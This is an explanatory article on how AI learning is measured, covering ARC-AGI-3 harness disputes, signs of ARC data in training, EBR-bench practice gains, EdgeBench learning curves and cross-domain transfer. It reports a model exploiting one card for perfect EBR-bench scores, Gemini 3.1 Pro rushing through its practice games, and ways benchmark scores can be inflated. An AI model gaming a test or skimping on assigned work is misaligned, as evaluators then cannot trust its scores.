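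momom2 also argues that the result is close to a yes-or-no measure of whether a model matches the best people, since it hides performance above human level. The change of baseline in April weakened this objection, because models now have to match a median player instead of one of the best. But a model that needs half as many actions as that player still gets almost the same score as one that needs slightly fewer, so a score of 100% doesn't show how much faster than people a model learns.

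Counting actions also leaves out the cost of thinking. GPT-6 Astra's run on the 55 semi-private games cost about $19,000 at its best-scoring setting, or about $340 per game. Human participants cost the Foundation $15 to $20 per game, at about nine games per session. The model used moves more efficiently than the humans did, but it cost roughly 20 times as much per game. The number of moves matters more than the cost when each move is slow, risky or irreversible, as in a laboratory, and the cost matters more when extra attempts are quick and safe.

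The number of actions a model takes includes both those used to find out how a game works and those used to carry out the solution. The Foundation estimates the second group separately, by counting the fewest actions that a player who already knew the rules would need. Subtracting this figure from a model's count would show how many actions went to learning and avoidable mistakes, but the headline score doesn't include this step. Since every game is new to the player, the score also doesn't measure whether a model would do better on a second attempt.

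### From below 1% to 100%

The winning entry in a trial competition in the summer of 2025 scored 12.58% on three hidden games. It was a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the screen and explored as many possibilities as it could. When the full benchmark appeared in March 2026, the best frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Opus 4.7 also scored below 1%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* reports that the Foundation examined 160 of these models' games and attributed the poor results to three recurring reasoning errors.

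Scores then rose quickly. By late July, GPT-5.6 Sol had an official score of 7.8%, though OpenAI disputes that score as a measure of the model's ability in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). Claude Opus 5 had reached 30.2%, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. On September 3, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gave the new model a separate score for each of two harnesses. The results for the newest models come from Faisal's report.

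| Model | Reported in 2026 | Official or Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | – | *ARC-AGI-3* |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | – | OpenAI |
| Claude Opus 5 | July | 30.2% | – | The Decoder |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% | ARC Prize |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% | Faisal |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | – | Faisal |
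| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% | Faisal |

GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in November, was the first model to score 100%. Its predecessor had already used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. OpenAI's published comparison shows a 92-point gap between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, but part of it comes from the harness, because only Astra had the Provider Adapter. The gap is 55 points with the Standard harness, which is much closer to the one Sol used.

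That is still a large improvement for a few months. But the Foundation bases each figure on a single run, so differences of up to a point or two, such as that between 99.9% and 100%, may mean nothing.

### What each harness lets a model keep

When a model discovers on turn 12 that a blue block opens a door, it can use that information on turn 13 only if the harness passes it on.

At launch, the Foundation's harness prompted the model to reply with an action and carried the whole reply forward to the next turn, so the model could write itself a note alongside its move. But frontier models do most of their thinking in private reasoning before they reply, and the harness discarded that reasoning after every move. It also deleted the oldest part of the record once the conversation exceeded 175,000 characters. A single screen contains 4,096 cells, so even at one character per cell, the record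 could hold at most 42 screens. People needed about 50 actions for one level of one public game, so a model could lose the beginning of a level before finishing it.

The Foundation now uses the Standard harness, which works on the same principle. It lets a model select which notes to carry forward throughout a game, and it is the same for every company's models.

The Provider Adapter harness uses features that the model's developer designed. It preserves the model's reasoning between turns, in a form that outsiders can't read. When the conversation grows too long, it replaces the older part with a summary, which is called compaction. These features let the model build on its earlier thinking instead of reconstructing it from notes.

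The Foundation tested GPT-6 Astra with both harnesses at several levels of reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much a model thinks before it acts.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Cost | Provider Adapter | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

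The usual comparison of 62.7% with 99.9% sets a maximum-effort score against a medium-effort one. Changing the harness alone shifts the score by 36 points at maximum effort and 60 points at medium effort. The 98.6% that Vellum mentioned for Astra is the maximum-effort score with the Provider Adapter, the same harness OpenAI used for its 99.9% at medium effort.

More effort raised the score by 24 points with the Standard harness but made almost no difference with the Provider Adapter. A plausible reason is that a model without its earlier reasoning has to work out the game again on every turn, and more thinking makes it more likely to succeed each time, while a model that keeps its reasoning has to do this only once. More effort also lowered the cost, because Astra needed fewer moves.

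Each pair of scores gives a learning gain in the same sense as for documents, except that the material is the model's own earlier thinking. At medium effort, Astra gained 60 of a possible 61 points from this material. The Provider Adapter also summarises old turns, so the comparison doesn't fully isolate the effect of the earlier thinking, but few published results for frontier models come closer to measuring how much a model gains from its own experience within a task.

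### OpenAI's case for keeping the reasoning

OpenAI investigated because GPT-5.6 Sol's score of 7.8% seemed inconsistent with its abilities elsewhere, which included finishing the video game Pokémon FireRed. Its researchers watched Sol play and saw it spend a long time on each move while making little progress. They traced much of this to the discarded reasoning and the deleted history.

They then ran the model on the public games with two ordinary settings from OpenAI's API, retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced a sixth as much text. Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no frontier model on the leaderboard had got past the first.

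OpenAI argues that this is the fairer test because it trains its models to reason with their earlier thoughts available and sells them that way. A harness that removes those thoughts tests the model under a condition that was absent from its training and that few users will create.

The comparison with people supports OpenAI. The Foundation says it tries to give humans and models the same procedure, so that neither has extra information. But people can remember why they made their earlier moves, so the harness that keeps a model's reasoning is closer to the human test in this respect than the one that discards it.

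The headline claim that Sol had overtaken Claude Opus 5 is much weaker, because it compares Sol's 38.3% on the public games with Opus 5's 30.2% on the official set. With the same harness, Sol did better on the public games than on the official ones. If its official score had also roughly tripled, it would have been about 22%, still below Opus 5's. The two settings also can't account for most of the low scores in March, since tripling 0.5% gives only 1.5%.

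### The Foundation's case for a neutral set-up

The Foundation's main worry is that people can build their own intelligence into a harness. To show this, it published a "harness" that scores 100% on the public games by replaying human moves. A less obvious version might tell the model to look for a controllable object first, or give it a tool for comparing screens. Either would raise the score because the designer had solved part of the problem.

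The Foundation also tested whether harnesses carry over to unfamiliar games. Researchers built harnesses around three public games, and the Foundation then tried them on the other public games, which the researchers couldn't access at the time. With a harness from Duke University, Claude Opus 4.6 went from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game, but it scored 0% on another game with or without the harness. The Foundation concludes that such harnesses don't carry over reliably.

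Two games are weak evidence for this. Only two of 14 people solved the second game, so the harness may have failed there because the game is hard. The first result also gives some support to OpenAI, because a model with an official score near zero mastered a game once it had a better way to use its history. The Duke harness let the model run code to search its past screens and moves. According to Faisal, a version of that approach won first place for papers in the 2026 competition.

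In his reply to OpenAI, Chollet accepted part of its argument. He ruled out harnesses designed for the benchmark but allowed general settings that every customer can use. The Decoder interprets this as a concession that the official score had put OpenAI at a disadvantage. Chollet acknowledged that using different settings for different companies could make comparisons uneven, but considered this acceptable if the Foundation reported the settings and costs clearly. The Foundation has since published results for the two harnesses separately.

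The competition shows that readable notes can also help a lot. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry based on an open Chinese model, compressed to run offline on a single graphics card. The system tests guesses about a game with short series of moves, then records confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable programs in files that remain available when the context window fills up. It scored 75.56 on the competition's public leaderboard without training on the test games, although one selected entry used weights that Frieder had trained further by reinforcement learning. The Foundation would class this as a purpose-built system, so the score doesn't show what the underlying model could do alone.

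### Which question each score answers

The Provider Adapter score is the right one for predicting what customers can do with a model, because customers can turn on the settings it uses. It is also the better guide for safety evaluators who want to know how well a model might learn to operate an unfamiliar system. An evaluator who used only the Standard harness would have scored GPT-6 Astra at 62.7%, even though an ordinary customer could get nearly perfect play from it.

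The Standard score measures how well a model learns when it retains only what it writes in notes. This ability is useful because people can read the notes and give them to another model or a colleague. A model that learns a game but can't record what it learned is also harder to supervise.

Neither score definitively ranks models by how quickly they learn. The Standard harness gives every model the same memory, but that memory suits some models better than others. Gemini 4 Argon loses 48 points when it has to rely on notes, while GPT-6.2 Astra loses 30. Claude Fable 5.2's 11-point lead over Astra with this harness could therefore mean that Fable learns faster or only that it writes better notes. Faisal gives no Provider Adapter score for Fable, and because two other models already score above 97% with that adapter, a score for Fable could show at most that all three have reached the top of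 the scale.

With the Provider Adapter, models now saturate the benchmark. The 1.15 limit hides any greater efficiency, but the action counts for each level could still separate the best models. The Foundation is instead preparing ARC-AGI-4 for early 2027. Faisal describes it as a test of whether models can invent new ideas.

### Signs that ARC data shaped training

These scores are evidence of fast learning only if the tasks are unfamiliar, and there are signs that the older puzzles no longer were. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think on ARC-AGI-2, it gave the model grids of numbers and mentioned neither the benchmark nor any colours. The model still called 3 green and 6 magenta in its reasoning, which are the colours those numbers stand for in ARC puzzles.

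The Foundation took this as strong evidence that ARC data was well represented in the model's training. Gemini did recognise the kind of test it was taking from the numbers alone, but that doesn't show it had memorised any answers. The public puzzles have been online since 2019, along with a lot of code that displays them in the standard colours, so a model could have learned the colours from ordinary web text.

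Without access to the private puzzles, a developer could still have a model invent new puzzles of the same type, solve them and check the solutions automatically, then train the model on the successful reasoning. Over millions of puzzles, this would cover most of the rules a private test is likely to use. The test would then measure how well the model applies what it has practised. The Foundation believes something like this happened with ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2, on purpose or by accident.

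Faisal reports that a network with only 76 million weights, given specialised training from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public leaderboard for ARC-AGI-2. That is higher than anyone in the field had scored on the private puzzles a year earlier. Since nobody would call so small a network generally intelligent, the result supports the objection that success on these puzzles may reflect aptitude for one class of problem.

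ARC-AGI-3's private games use different mechanics from the few public ones, which makes such training harder but not impossible. Since March, any developer could have had a model write thousands of small games that come without instructions, then practise on them. Such practice may explain part of the rise in scores from below 1% to 99.9% in less than six months, but outsiders can't tell how much.

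The Foundation found that GPT-6 Astra turned each game into a compact set of logical rules and invented its own shorthand for tracking the state of play. Even if Astra learned this method by practising on similar games, it still had to work out the rules of each new one. In that case, the score would measure fast learning within a familiar kind of task, which is narrower than fast learning in general.

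### Can a model reuse the rule it inferred?

A model may also reach a correct answer without using the intended rule. *PotARCin* (Beger, Yi and Mitchell, September 2026) tested this with five further tasks for each ARC-AGI-1 puzzle. Mitchell also sits on the academic panel that reviews the Foundation's methods. The examples in the table use the puzzle in which grey cells determine the colours of the rows.

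| Test | What the model has to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Definition | Write a program that applies the rule | Colour any row according to its grey cell |
| Classification | Judge whether each of five pairs follows the rule | Reject a pair with one row in the wrong colour |
| Constrained generation | Create a new pair that follows the rule | Draw a new input and its correct output |
| Editing | Repair a pair that breaks the rule | Correct the wrong row |
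| Inversion | Find an input that would produce a given output | Place grey cells to match the coloured rows |

A person who understands the rule should be able to do all five. Programs grade the answers by applying the true rule, so no human or model has to judge them. The incorrect pairs include mistakes that people made on the same puzzles and outputs from deliberately damaged programs, which makes them harder to spot than random errors.

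Beger and colleagues tested GPT-5.4, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 and two Chinese models, MiniMax M2.5 and Kimi K2.5. On the standard test, the first three solved 84% to 89% of the puzzles, MiniMax solved 72.9% and Kimi solved 63.4%. When a puzzle counted only if the model passed all five further tests, the five models' scores fell to between 21% and 58%, and Kimi no longer had the lowest score. In one case, GPT-5.4 produced the correct output grid but failed all five further tests.

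Part of the drop comes from requiring a model to pass all five tests, as with the all-items rule in CL-bench. A model with an independent 90% chance of passing each test would pass all five 59% of the time. The top score of 58% is therefore consistent with a model that can reuse most rules but makes occasional mistakes. A score of 21% corresponds to about 73% per test, which is harder to explain by occasional mistakes.

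Better evidence comes from puzzles on which a model wrote a correct program for the rule. Models often contradicted their own program on the other tests, even though the program showed that they could work out the rule. But each test began in a new conversation, so the model had to infer the rule again. GPT-5.4's results also varied when Beger and colleagues repeated the whole evaluation. It passed all five tests on 185 puzzles in one run and 188 in the other, but on only 146 in both. Some of the contradictions may therefore arise because the model finds the rule on most attempts but not all.

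Some failures may come from the puzzles themselves, because a few examples can fit more than one rule. An earlier project extended the grey-cell puzzle's rule to wider grids by dividing each row into three regions. That version fits every example, but a solver would have little reason to think of it. Beger and colleagues reduced this problem, but didn't eliminate it, by choosing new examples that closely resemble the original ones.

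OpenAI's o3 and Claude Opus 4.6 reportedly trained on the public puzzles, and the other models probably did too, which should give them an advantage on those puzzles. Beger and colleagues therefore wrote 50 new puzzles, called P-ARC. On these, the models passed all five tests only 1% to 8% of the time. If the tests were independent, that would mean passing each one about 40% to 60% of the time.

The fall from 21–58% to 1–8% could mean that familiarity with the public puzzles had helped, but the new puzzles are also harder. Beger and colleagues place them between ARC-AGI-1 and ARC-AGI-2 in difficulty. They kept a puzzle if at least one of two or three team members solved it in the ordinary way, and they did not test how people do on the other five tasks. They also ran most of the models at low reasoning effort to limit costs. The result is a reason for caution about models from early 2026,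 but the much stronger models that followed might do considerably better.

ARC-AGI-3 partly tests whether a model understands a game's rules, because its later levels require players to combine rules from earlier ones and count most toward the score. A model that found the right moves without understanding them would usually fail those levels. An evaluator could test understanding more directly by pausing a game, asking the model to predict the screen after a series of moves it hasn't tried, and then running those moves to check the prediction.

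## Do models improve with practice?

ARC-AGI-3 gives a model one attempt at each game, so it measures how well the model handles a task it has not tried before. It does not measure improvement over repeated attempts. A model that plays well at first may be no better ten games later, and a person who loses badly at a new board game may win on the tenth try.

Improvement from one model to the next can also be mistaken for improvement with practice. According to Epoch AI's page listing Benjamin Ou's reports, frontier models in October 2026 were winning over 90% of games of Slay the Spire, a card game, at the easiest setting, while a few months earlier they could barely beat it. Those figures compare older models with newer ones, so they don't show whether any model got better by playing.

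### Scores by attempt

To measure improvement, an evaluator has the model attempt the same task several times, lets it keep a record of what happened, and scores each attempt. The slope of a straight line fitted to the scores is the average change per attempt. The evaluator then repeats the series but wipes the model's memory after each attempt. This control shows how much the scores vary when nothing carries over.

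In the invented example below, the score is the number of objectives the model completes in a game.

| Attempt | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| With memory | 6 | 7 | 9 | 10 | 12 | +1.5 |
| Memory wiped | 6 | 7 | 5 | 7 | 6 | 0 |
| Best so far, memory wiped | 6 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | +0.2 |

The practice gain is a learning gain in which the material is the model's record of its earlier attempts:

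**practice gain = score on late attempts with memory − score on late attempts without memory**

On the fifth attempt it is 12 − 6, or 6 objectives. The bottom row shows that a model that learns nothing still appears to improve if the evaluator reports its best result so far, because that figure can rise by luck but never fall.

### EBR-bench at launch

Epoch AI built EBR-bench around Earthborne Rangers, a board game in which a player explores a wilderness and completes objectives. The game is obscure enough that models are unlikely to have memorised it, and it consists almost entirely of cards, so poor vision does not hinder them much. A model plays the first five in-game days repeatedly and can complete up to 21 objectives each time. One playthrough takes an experienced person two to four hours.

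Epoch AI's *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) reported the first results on July 1. Models played the game 10 or 30 times with access to the rulebook, a card database and a map. Epoch AI encouraged them to take notes and told them only the final 20% of playthroughs would count. The scores of GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed roughly flat over 30 playthroughs, far below the 20 objectives one experienced player had completed. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 outscored their predecessors from the year before only because they started higher.

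How the models played explains much of this. Taking "fatigue" removes cards from a player's deck, and the day ends when the deck runs out. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. A random player takes 3.5 and gets about five. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 both took 2.1, which left them fewer than eight rounds a day. They didn't get better at avoiding fatigue.

The models also experimented very little. Players build a 24-card deck before each playthrough, and Epoch AI estimates that the strongest deck may allow twice the score of the weakest. There are 32 basic types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice games, and one model used the same type in all of them. A person with 24 practice games would probably try more decks. Gemini 3.1 Pro also rushed through its last few practice games to get to the scored ones.

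Epoch AI then gave the models a strategy guide containing all the advice an experienced player could think of. The guide added only 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model. The models made limited use of even good notes, so poor note-taking was not their only problem. A later guide with step-by-step instructions helped more, so the first guide's results understated how much the right notes could help.

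### From no gain to a nearly human one

Epoch AI launched its benchmark without a no-practice control but added one on July 27, as described on the benchmark's page, *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)*. A model plays eight practice games and then two scored games, and its result is the better of the two scores. In the control, the model plays only two games and is told that both count. The model's learning score is the difference between its results with and without practice.

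| When | Models | Improvement |
|---|---|---|
| July 2026 | GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, Gemini 3.1 Pro | None over 30 playthroughs |
| End of July | Models that Epoch AI had tested by then | Learning scores near zero or negative |
| October | Claude Opus 5.5 | 5 objectives, in one experimental setting |
| October | Other frontier models | 2 to 3 objectives |
| November or later | Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon, Claude Fable 5.2 | Substantial, and almost as large as people's |

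The last row comes from Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, which calls these three models the first to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. Fable 5.2 came out in November, so this result is at most a few weeks old. The claim that they were first seems to conflict with the five objectives that Opus 5.5 gained by October. Perhaps Opus 5.5 made its gain outside the default settings, since Epoch AI also runs the game with teams of agents and with different rules about which cards a player may use.

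Epoch AI added one of those rules in September, when it banned a card that GPT-6 Astra had exploited to get a perfect score on more than half of its attempts. The card let the model bypass much of the fatigue and travel that make the game hard. The best human participant had used the same trick, so it was legitimate play, but Epoch AI wanted to test more than whether a model could find "one weird trick". Tests on several other strong models showed no significant effect from the ban.

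Finding such a card by experiment is a narrow form of learning, since a player needs to note only one fact to repeat the success. Learning to manage fatigue involves many small decisions that depend on the state of the game. Scores by attempt can help distinguish the two kinds of learning, because scores tend to jump when a player finds a trick and rise gradually when its general play improves. Astra's perfect games also don't imply that it improved much with practice. If Ou is right about which models first improved substantially, those games probably owed more to how well Astra played from the start.

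The newer models took a somewhat different test from the models tested at launch. Epoch AI originally averaged the scored games and now takes the better of two, which raises scores even if play stays the same. Since late August, the prompt has also made it clearer that the model has to discover the objectives. These changes make July scores hard to compare with November scores. They matter less for the learning score, provided Epoch AI runs both conditions under the same version of the test.

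### The human comparison

Epoch AI recruited 15 people between mid-July and mid-August from its benchmark creators' personal and professional networks, and 13 stayed in the study. They earned $30 an hour for up to 60 hours, with bonuses of 25% or 50% for high scores. They played through a text interface and had the same information as the models. They could practise for up to eight games before playing two scored games, and could start the scored games early if they declared this in advance. The best score was 21 out of 21.

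Nobody can erase a person's memory of eight practice games, so Epoch AI had to calculate human improvement differently:

- **Models:** better of the last two games − better of two games in a separate run without practice
- **People:** better of the last two games − better of their own first two games

The human figure could be too high, because the participants knew that their first two games would not count and may have spent them exploring. Epoch AI acknowledges this, but found no one in the game records who treated the early games as throwaways. The figure could also underestimate how fast a beginner learns, because some participants already knew Earthborne Rangers and had less to learn. "Almost as much as humans" therefore means almost as much as this particular group, and 13 people is too few for a precise estimate.

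The control for the models is also imperfect. A model that plays two games can use what it learned in the first to play the second, so the learning score leaves out whatever a model learns from a single playthrough. A model that learns very quickly could improve greatly in its first game, reach the same level in both conditions, and get a learning score of zero.

Counting wins and objectives can also miss changes in how someone plays. Yingying Guo and colleagues compared 32 students with four AI agents designed to improve themselves, according to *Guo ら* (Fukai, 2026), a Japanese digest of their study. The students played 709 matches of three competitive games. Guo and colleagues measured whether players chose the move with the largest immediate reward or one that brought a reward later. On measures specific to each game, 11 of 12, 10 of 11 and 8 of 9 students improved. The agents' improvements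 tended to be short-lived and intermittent. The agents reflected on their games, but Guo and colleagues concluded that the agents could not turn those reflections into lasting changes in behaviour.

Epoch AI also tracks comparable measures in EBR-bench, namely fatigue, injuries and travel. If a model's score rises while its fatigue per round stays at 2.1, it has probably found a better deck or route without getting better at basic tactics.

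### A sequence of related problems

A model that replays one game can succeed by writing down a winning plan and repeating it. *EvaLearn* (2025) avoids this by giving models a series of different but related problems. The model can't reuse an earlier answer, so it has to carry over something more general, such as a method or a common mistake to avoid.

EvaLearn tested nine frontier models in 2025, using five metrics that cover both how much a model improves and how quickly. Models that reasoned before answering usually improved more, and faster, than those that did not. But models with higher scores on ordinary tests had no clear advantage in learning across all types of task, so an evaluator could not have used a standard leaderboard to rank the nine by how well they learn. Learning speed also varied a lot between types of task.

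A sequence of different problems needs its own control, because the later problems may be easier. Suppose a model solves 50% of the problems that come first and 70% of those that come last. If it solves 65% of the last problems when it attempts each one without the earlier problems, only 5 of the 20 points come from experience. Shuffling the order for each run would spread easy and hard problems evenly across the sequence, so the change in solve rate over the sequence would reflect only experience.

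All nine models are now more than a year old, so their individual results have little bearing on Fable 5.2 or GPT-6.2 Astra. The method would work just as well on these newer models.

### EdgeBench and its learning curve

In real work, practice often means improving one project over many hours. *EdgeBench* (2026), a July paper from the Chinese company ByteDance, has 134 tasks of this type in scientific discovery, software engineering, optimisation, professional work, formal mathematics and games. An agent works on each task for at least 12 hours and receives detailed feedback as it works. Selected runs continued beyond 72 hours, according to the project page, ByteDance Seed's *EdgeBench* (2026).

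The paper's main finding is that agents' overall performance follows a log-sigmoid curve. A sigmoid is an S-shaped curve that rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. A log-sigmoid has this shape when the horizontal axis shows the logarithm of time, so that each doubling of time takes up the same distance. A standard version is:

**score at time t = ceiling ÷ (1 + (midpoint ÷ t)^steepness)**

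The ceiling is the score the agent approaches but never reaches, and the midpoint is the time it takes to get halfway there. With a ceiling of 60, a midpoint of 3 hours and a steepness of 1, an agent scores 15 after one hour, 30 after three and 48 after 12. It gains only 9.6 more points over the next 60 hours, reaching 57.6.

The curve has an R² of 0.998, meaning it accounts for 99.8% of the variation in the scores. An evaluator could therefore run an agent for 12 hours and use the curve to estimate what it would achieve in 24. However, the curve describes overall performance and doesn't reliably predict when an agent will succeed at a particular task. An agent may make no progress on one task for five hours and then solve it in a minute, and the curve is smooth because it averages many such jumps at different times.

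The curve's shape also doesn't show that the agent is learning. EdgeBench scores the best result so far, which can rise through repeated guessing alone. Suppose an agent learns nothing and makes independent random guesses, each equally likely to score anywhere between 0 and 100. On average, its best score is 50 after one guess, 67 after two, 80 after four and 91 after ten. After n guesses, the average is 100 × n ÷ (n + 1), which is exactly the log-sigmoid above with a ceiling of 100, a midpoint of one guess and a steepness of 1.

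Real agents receive feedback and presumably use it, so random guessing is unlikely to explain all of their progress. Separating the effect of feedback from that of guessing requires a control, such as several short runs that start afresh and add up to the length of one long run. If the best of twelve one-hour runs matched a single 12-hour run, the longer experience would have added nothing.

EdgeBench also reports that learning speed roughly doubles every three months across generations of models. If this means that the time needed to reach the same result halves every three months, progress that took 12 hours would take 45 minutes a year later, which would matter to anyone who sets time limits on safety tests. But a newer model can reach a given score sooner either because it learns faster or because it knew more at the start. Comparing how long two models take to improve from the same intermediate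 score would partly separate these explanations.

### Notes, computation and luck

More attempts also use more computation. *Avalon-M1* (2026) gives a rough idea of how much this can help by comparing a single agent with small organisations of agents on 49 EdgeBench tasks. The organisations scored higher after about 0.4 hours. After 12 hours, the single agent averaged 0.185, while organisations that could hire two and four agents averaged 0.192 and 0.198, at most 7% higher. Running more agents in parallel therefore helped only slightly, so extra computation alone seems unlikely to explain a large improvement on such tasks. This is an imperfect test, because the agents could also divide up the work and share results.

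EBR-bench handles extra attempts better than EdgeBench because practice games don't count toward the score. It takes the better of two games in both conditions, so each has the same chance of a lucky result. If a model has a 10% chance of a lucky, high-scoring game, it has a 19% chance of at least one in two attempts and a 65% chance in ten. If Epoch AI reported the best of all ten games, the model would seem to improve a great deal through luck.

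Chance still affects the averages, especially because Epoch AI cut its larger experiments from ten runs to five. If results typically vary by about 3 objectives from run to run, the difference between two averages of five runs has a standard error of about 1.9. A learning score of 2 could then easily be due to chance, while a score of 5 probably would not be.

The recent gains most likely come from the models' notes. Generality Labs, a company that Epoch AI hired to audit the benchmark, pointed out that a model can carry lessons forward only through its notes and its compaction summaries. Notes were also important in ARC-AGI-3, where ARC Prize was struck by how precise GPT-6 Astra's notes were. In July, the auditors found that models left contradictions in their notes and recorded anecdotes instead of strategy. Epoch AI has since observed that more capable models write better notes and have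 higher learning scores.

The auditors considered the game "extremely well constructed" but argued that the set-up failed to bring out how much models could learn. They suggested making models reorganise their notes regularly and warning them before each compaction. Epoch AI declined because it wants to measure whether a model manages its own memory without such help. It also accepted that the benchmark probably doesn't show the most that models can learn. A learning score near zero therefore means a model didn't improve with this set-up. A company that organised the model's notes for it might get a better result.

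Memory settings can affect scores as much as practice does. In August, Epoch AI compared two thresholds for compaction. GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher when compaction began earlier, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. These differences equal about 2.8 and 2.5 objectives, as much as most frontier models gained from practice in October. Epoch AI now uses a threshold of 250,000 tokens for every model except the Fable series, which has a higher one.

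An evaluator could test the notes by giving them to a model that has never played, much as Si and colleagues swapped skill files between models. If the second model scores as well as the first did after practice, the notes account for the improvement. If it doesn't, the first model may be better at applying them.

### Raw gain and room to improve

In the earlier tax code example, dividing each gain by the room left for improvement narrowed the gap between two models. It can also reverse the ranking of two models, as in the invented example below, where they play a game with 21 objectives.

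| Model | Before practice | After practice | Raw gain | Share of remaining room |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| G | 4 | 10 | 6 | 6 of 17 (35%) |
| H | 15 | 19 | 4 | 4 of 6 (67%) |

G gains six objectives and H gains four, but H's four are two-thirds of those it had previously missed. Raw gains can mislead because the first objectives in a game are often the easiest, so G's six may have taken less learning than H's four. The share of missed objectives that a model goes on to complete is unstable near the maximum score. A model that goes from 20 to the maximum of 21 achieves 100% of its possible gain by completing one more objective, which could be luck.

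Calculating the share of possible gain also requires knowing the maximum score. If the game had 40 objectives and the models' scores were the same, G would have achieved 17% of its possible gain and H 16%, so G would be ahead on both measures. This is a serious problem for open-ended research tasks, where nobody knows the best possible result. The maximum is uncertain even on EBR-bench, because the best participant used the card that Epoch AI later banned, so 21 may now be harder or impossible to reach.

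Publishing the scores before and after practice lets readers calculate both measures. For safety testing, the score after practice matters most, so H's 19 would be more worrying than G's 10 even though G gained more.

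## Does training in one domain improve performance in another?

Notes help a model only while it has them, but training changes the model for every later user, including in subjects the developer never meant to improve. A model trained heavily on software might also get better at chemistry or worse at answering legal questions, and a developer who tests only software would not find out.

### The basic experiment

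To measure transfer from domain A to domain B, an evaluator starts with three copies of the same model. One copy gets no further training, one is trained on A, and one is trained on B. The evaluator then gives all three the same test on B. If they score 40%, 46% and 60%, respectively, training on A added 6 points and training on B added 20.

**transfer ratio = gain on B from training on A ÷ gain on B from training on B**

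The ratio is 6 ÷ 20, or 0.3, so training on A gave 30% of the gain from training on B directly. A ratio of 1 means that training on A helped as much as training on B, and a negative ratio means that training on A lowered performance on B. The ratio is unreliable when training on B barely helps. If the gain from training on B is only 2 points, a chance difference of 1 point in the gain from training on A changes the ratio by 0.5.

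In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) ran a very similar experiment on Qwen3-4B, a small open model. They used reinforcement learning to train each copy on 5,000 prompts, either mathematics problems or open-ended chat requests. The reward came either from a program that checked the final answer or from a reward model, a separate model that predicts which responses people would prefer. The table shows some of the scores, in percent.

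| Training | MATH500 (mathematics) | AIME (competition mathematics) | HumanEval (programming) | AlpacaEval 2 (conversation) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6 | 7.7 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
| Mathematics, answer checker | 79.8 | 14.3 | 82.9 | 29.9 |
| Mathematics, reward model | 78.8 | 12.5 | 81.1 | 34.3 |
| Chat, reward model | 79.2 | 11.7 | 82.3 | 61.2 |

When the reward model was used for both chat and mathematics training, chat training added 7.6 points on MATH500 and mathematics training added 7.2, a ratio of 1.06. On AlpacaEval, mathematics training added 30.0 points and chat training added 56.9, a ratio of 0.53. Developers usually use an answer checker for mathematics training instead. This gives ratios of 0.93 and 0.45, but the copies of the model then differ in their reward as well as their subject.

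The ratio also depends on the test. On the much harder AIME problems, chat training produced only 61% of the gain from mathematics training with the answer checker. The ratio can't be calculated for programming because no copy of the model was trained on it, but mathematics training raised programming scores by more than 20 points.

Some of these gains could come from learning the answer format the grader expects. Yin and colleagues checked this on MATH500 and found that the untrained model had reasoned correctly but formatted its answer wrongly on only 1.8% of problems. Formatting can therefore explain at most 1.8 points of the 7 to 8 point gain.

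### Transfer matrices

With more than two domains, an evaluator can arrange the gains in a transfer matrix, with a row for each training domain and a column for each test domain. A row shows how widely training in that domain helps, and a column shows how easily that domain benefits from training in the others. Six domains need six training runs and produce 36 cells, 30 of which measure transfer. This takes little compute for small models. Each of Yin and colleagues' runs took about three hours on one machine with eight graphics cards.

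*Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* (Cheng, Hao and colleagues, 2025) reports such a matrix for Qwen2.5 models with 7 billion and 32 billion weights, using 3,000 training examples per domain. Performance in mathematics, code and science improved after training in other domains. Performance on logic puzzles, questions about tables and "simulation" (predicting what a program will output) improved mainly after training on data from the same domain. The pattern was similar at both sizes. Cheng and colleagues suggest that pre-training had included so much mathematics, code and science that almost any further training brought those skills out.

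Difficulty also mattered within a domain. Training on other subjects raised scores on easy programming tests much more than on hard ones. Cheng and colleagues found that training a model only on harder mathematics problems, instead of a mixture, raised its score on the 2024 AIME from 15.8% to 21.7% but lowered its HumanEval score from 82.3% to 73.1%. Two sets of mathematics problems can therefore transfer quite differently, which makes "mathematics" too broad a label for a row.

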